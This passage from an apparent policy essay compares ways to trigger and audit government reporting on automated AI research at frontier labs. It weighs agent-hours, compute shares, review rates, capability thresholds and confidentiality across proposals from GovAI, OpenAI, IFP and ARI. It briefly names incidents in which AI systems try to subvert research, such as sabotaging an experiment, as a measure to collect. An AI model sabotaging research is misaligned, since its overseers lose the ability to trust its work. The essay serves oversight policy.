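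Absolute counts also fail to show who is in charge. One of the measures that the Apollo paper criticises, the volume of code, is an absolute amount. So are the 10,000 agents and 130 billion tokens of the Navier–Stokes run, which the paper uses to show how inflated the figures have become. Unlike a share, an absolute count has no ceiling, so it keeps showing growth after every lab has passed the threshold.

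Interpreting how much activity people review requires a count of total activity. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review about 0.0001% of agent activity at Anthropic, or less, by dividing the roughly 50 transcripts people review each week by the estimated total. Without the total, a regulator would know only that people had read 50 transcripts, which would be thorough review at a lab that produced 200 transcripts.

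#### Review and decision-making as triggers

Most of the proposed measures can't trigger a reporting duty. For example, a lab doesn't know that its reviewers miss 30% of planted flaws until it plants some, and it may not do that until a law requires it. These measures belong in the filing, after a different test is used to determine who must file.

One possible trigger is the amount of compute that agents may use without approval. A law might require a report once a lab lets its agents start jobs of more than 1,000 chip-hours without approval. This would cover the lab with 50 powerful agents. The evidence would be in the lab's permission settings, and Chan and colleagues rate compiling lists of such permissions as moderately to highly feasible. They also warn that human approval could be perfunctory. A lab could avoid the trigger by having one engineer approve hundreds of jobs a day.

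A trigger could also be based on the flag for a line of research in which AI leads every task. It would catch such a line at a lab of any size, whereas a company-wide average can hide it. If a lab has 100 equally large lines and AI leads every task in one and none in the others, the average is 1%. But the company decides where one line ends and the next begins, and it could remove the flag by giving a person one small task in the line.

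The Apollo paper therefore makes a strong argument about what a filing should contain, but a weaker one about when filing should start. ARI's blueprint already includes part of that content, since it would require companies to report how much of the agents' output people examine. The planted flaws would also show whether those people notice problems.

### What GovAI, OpenAI and IFP propose

Chan and colleagues, at GovAI, want governments to build systems for confidential reporting, possibly with industry-wide aggregates. Besides the compute breakdown and the capital share, they suggest starting with two measures that don't count work. One is the number and severity of incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research, for example by sabotaging an experiment. The other is a survey of how AI contributes to high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a training run, including whether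 people adopted an AI system's recommendation without significant changes.

They don't set a level at which reporting should begin. They list calibrating regulatory thresholds as one of the decisions their metrics could inform, which implies collecting the figures first. That order makes sense, because a legislature that chose a threshold today would be relying on a few numbers that two companies decided to publish.

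OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would require companies to publish reports on several subjects, including how they "responsibly track progress towards RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development). Companies could redact trade secrets and security details. They would also share suitable measurements with CAISI, and independent CAISI-certified assessors would check them periodically.

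A duty to describe how a company tracks progress is weaker than a duty to publish the result, because a company could explain its method in detail and redact the numbers. The measurements sent to CAISI would matter more, but CAISI would first have to develop the methods. OpenAI's blueprint doesn't specify whether the measurements should be shares, amounts or something else.

Under OpenAI's plan, the threshold for independent assessments would be a level of capability. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, repeats this three months later in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, and says the rules should apply to a handful of well-resourced laboratories and not to start-ups. OpenAI would be one of the regulated companies. Its plan would also override state laws on the same frontier risks, so the federal law might well cancel any usage trigger a state had adopted by then.

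IFP would rather companies publish information than file it confidentially. Fist and colleagues ask companies to publish, among other things, the ratio of compute used for AI-designed experiments to compute used for human-designed ones, and how often people review each type of task or intervene in it. They think the public interest in this information outweighs concerns about commercial sensitivity, except for some cutting-edge breakthroughs. GovAI, however, rates very similar compute data as highly sensitive.

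IFP would leave this publication voluntary, which is in tension with one of its own criteria, that policy shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. If one company publishes its figures and its competitors don't, the competitors learn from them without disclosing anything in return. A legal duty would apply to all of them equally.

Besides collecting voluntary figures, IFP's plan would have CAISI place staff inside frontier companies, and the government might learn more from them than from a quarterly number. CAISI would also develop guidelines with thresholds for unacceptable risk from automated AI R&D. If one were crossed, the government would consider moving people and compute towards safety research, society's defences and wider use of existing AI. These thresholds might be based on how fast models improve or what they can do, which are effects of automation rather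 than measures of its amount. But by the time improvement has visibly sped up, a regulator has already lost some of the warning it wanted.

According to Fist and colleagues, the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, takes a similar approach. It would require reports on an internal model that has shown, unprompted, that it can "materially accelerate or automate" advanced AI research. This trigger uses neither an absolute nor a proportional threshold. A company would have to judge what "materially" means. A model's capability might also differ from its use, since a company might rarely use a model that could automate research, or heavily use one that could not.

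### Letting the definition of the frontier move

Requiring every covered company to report works only as well as the test for which companies are covered. The usual test is a threshold of 10^26 operations, which the Center for Data Innovation argues has no strong technical basis. The figure comes from a 2023 executive order, issued when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025.

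The think tank wants Congress to have CAISI consult industry, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities, and update it regularly. It points to the EU's AI Act, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The Act also lets the European Commission change the compute threshold without new legislation, and lets a developer whose model meets the threshold argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests.

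With a moving definition, a usage law would cover a lab that distilled a dangerous model for a few million dollars, which ARI's tests would miss. But the definition is based on the models a lab has built and doesn't measure how it built them, so it could miss a lab that automates nearly all its research with a model that falls short of the frontier.

Legislators could apply the same idea to usage and cover any lab that uses at least a tenth as many agent-hours as the heaviest user. The threshold would then rise and fall with the industry without an index or a review. If the heaviest user went from 20 million agent-hours a month to 100 million, the threshold would rise from two million to ten million.

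If the threshold were a tenth of the leading company's use, a lab couldn't tell whether the law applied to it without knowing a competitor's confidential figure. The regulator could publish the threshold each quarter, but anyone could multiply it by ten to learn how much the leader used. Rounding to broad bands would hide the exact figure but make the rule less precise. A capability test creates a milder form of uncertainty about who is covered, since a company may not know whether its model qualifies until someone has tested it.

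### Confidentiality and the choice of unit

A share seems safer to disclose than an amount. A competitor who learns that a company's agents use 20% of its compute doesn't learn how many chips the company has. But if the total is public, the share reveals the amount. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, so if it disclosed that agents had used 10% of its compute by cost, readers could calculate that they had used about $890 million worth.

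A usage trigger reveals information about a lab's AI use even when every filing is secret. Outsiders who learn that a lab has started to file know that it has passed one million agent-hours. If the law requires a new filing after each doubling, the filing dates show how fast the lab's usage is growing. When every covered company files on the same day each quarter, filing reveals only that the company meets the coverage test.

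Aggregate figures protect companies less when only a few report. Suppose three labs report a combined 30 million agent-hours. A lab that used 10 million would know that the other two used 20 million between them. If only two labs reported, each could work out the other's exact figure. ARI proposes keeping the filings confidential, exempting trade secrets from freedom of information requests and publishing an annual aggregate report. Companies would have to publish their own summaries only for safety, evaluation and oversight, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public.

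### What an auditor can check

A ratio is more prone to error than an absolute figure because both of its parts can be wrong. If a lab undercounts its agent-hours by 10% and overcounts its human hours by 10%, its ratio falls by 18%, so a true 3.5 becomes 2.9 and the lab drops below a three-to-one threshold. The same undercount lowers an absolute count of agent-hours by only 10%. An auditor also has to examine two sets of records for a ratio, and a company's records of salaried researchers' hours are among its worst.

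Auditors could check tokens and compute fairly well, and agent-hours if the law defined them tightly. They could regrade a sample of tasks to check a company's automation levels. In tests that use planted flaws, auditors would have to plant the flaws themselves, because a company that ran its own test could choose easy ones or warn its reviewers.

Under ARI's plan, if a filing warranted a closer look, the regulator could examine the company itself or send an accredited private verifier with secure access to its internal records. A company would face penalties for knowingly false statements or for failing to keep the required records, but not for a truthful disclosure or for a mistake that it found and corrected in good faith. That last protection is useful because companies are still learning how to measure their internal AI use, and a lab that discovers an unlogged tool should want to correct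 its earlier figures.

Record-keeping requirements may matter more than the first choice of unit. If companies must keep the start and end times of each session, the tokens in each request and the source of each computing job, a regulator that switches from agent-hours to tokens or compute can recalculate earlier quarters in the new unit. If companies keep only the totals they filed, the regulator will have figures in the new unit only from the day it changes the rule.
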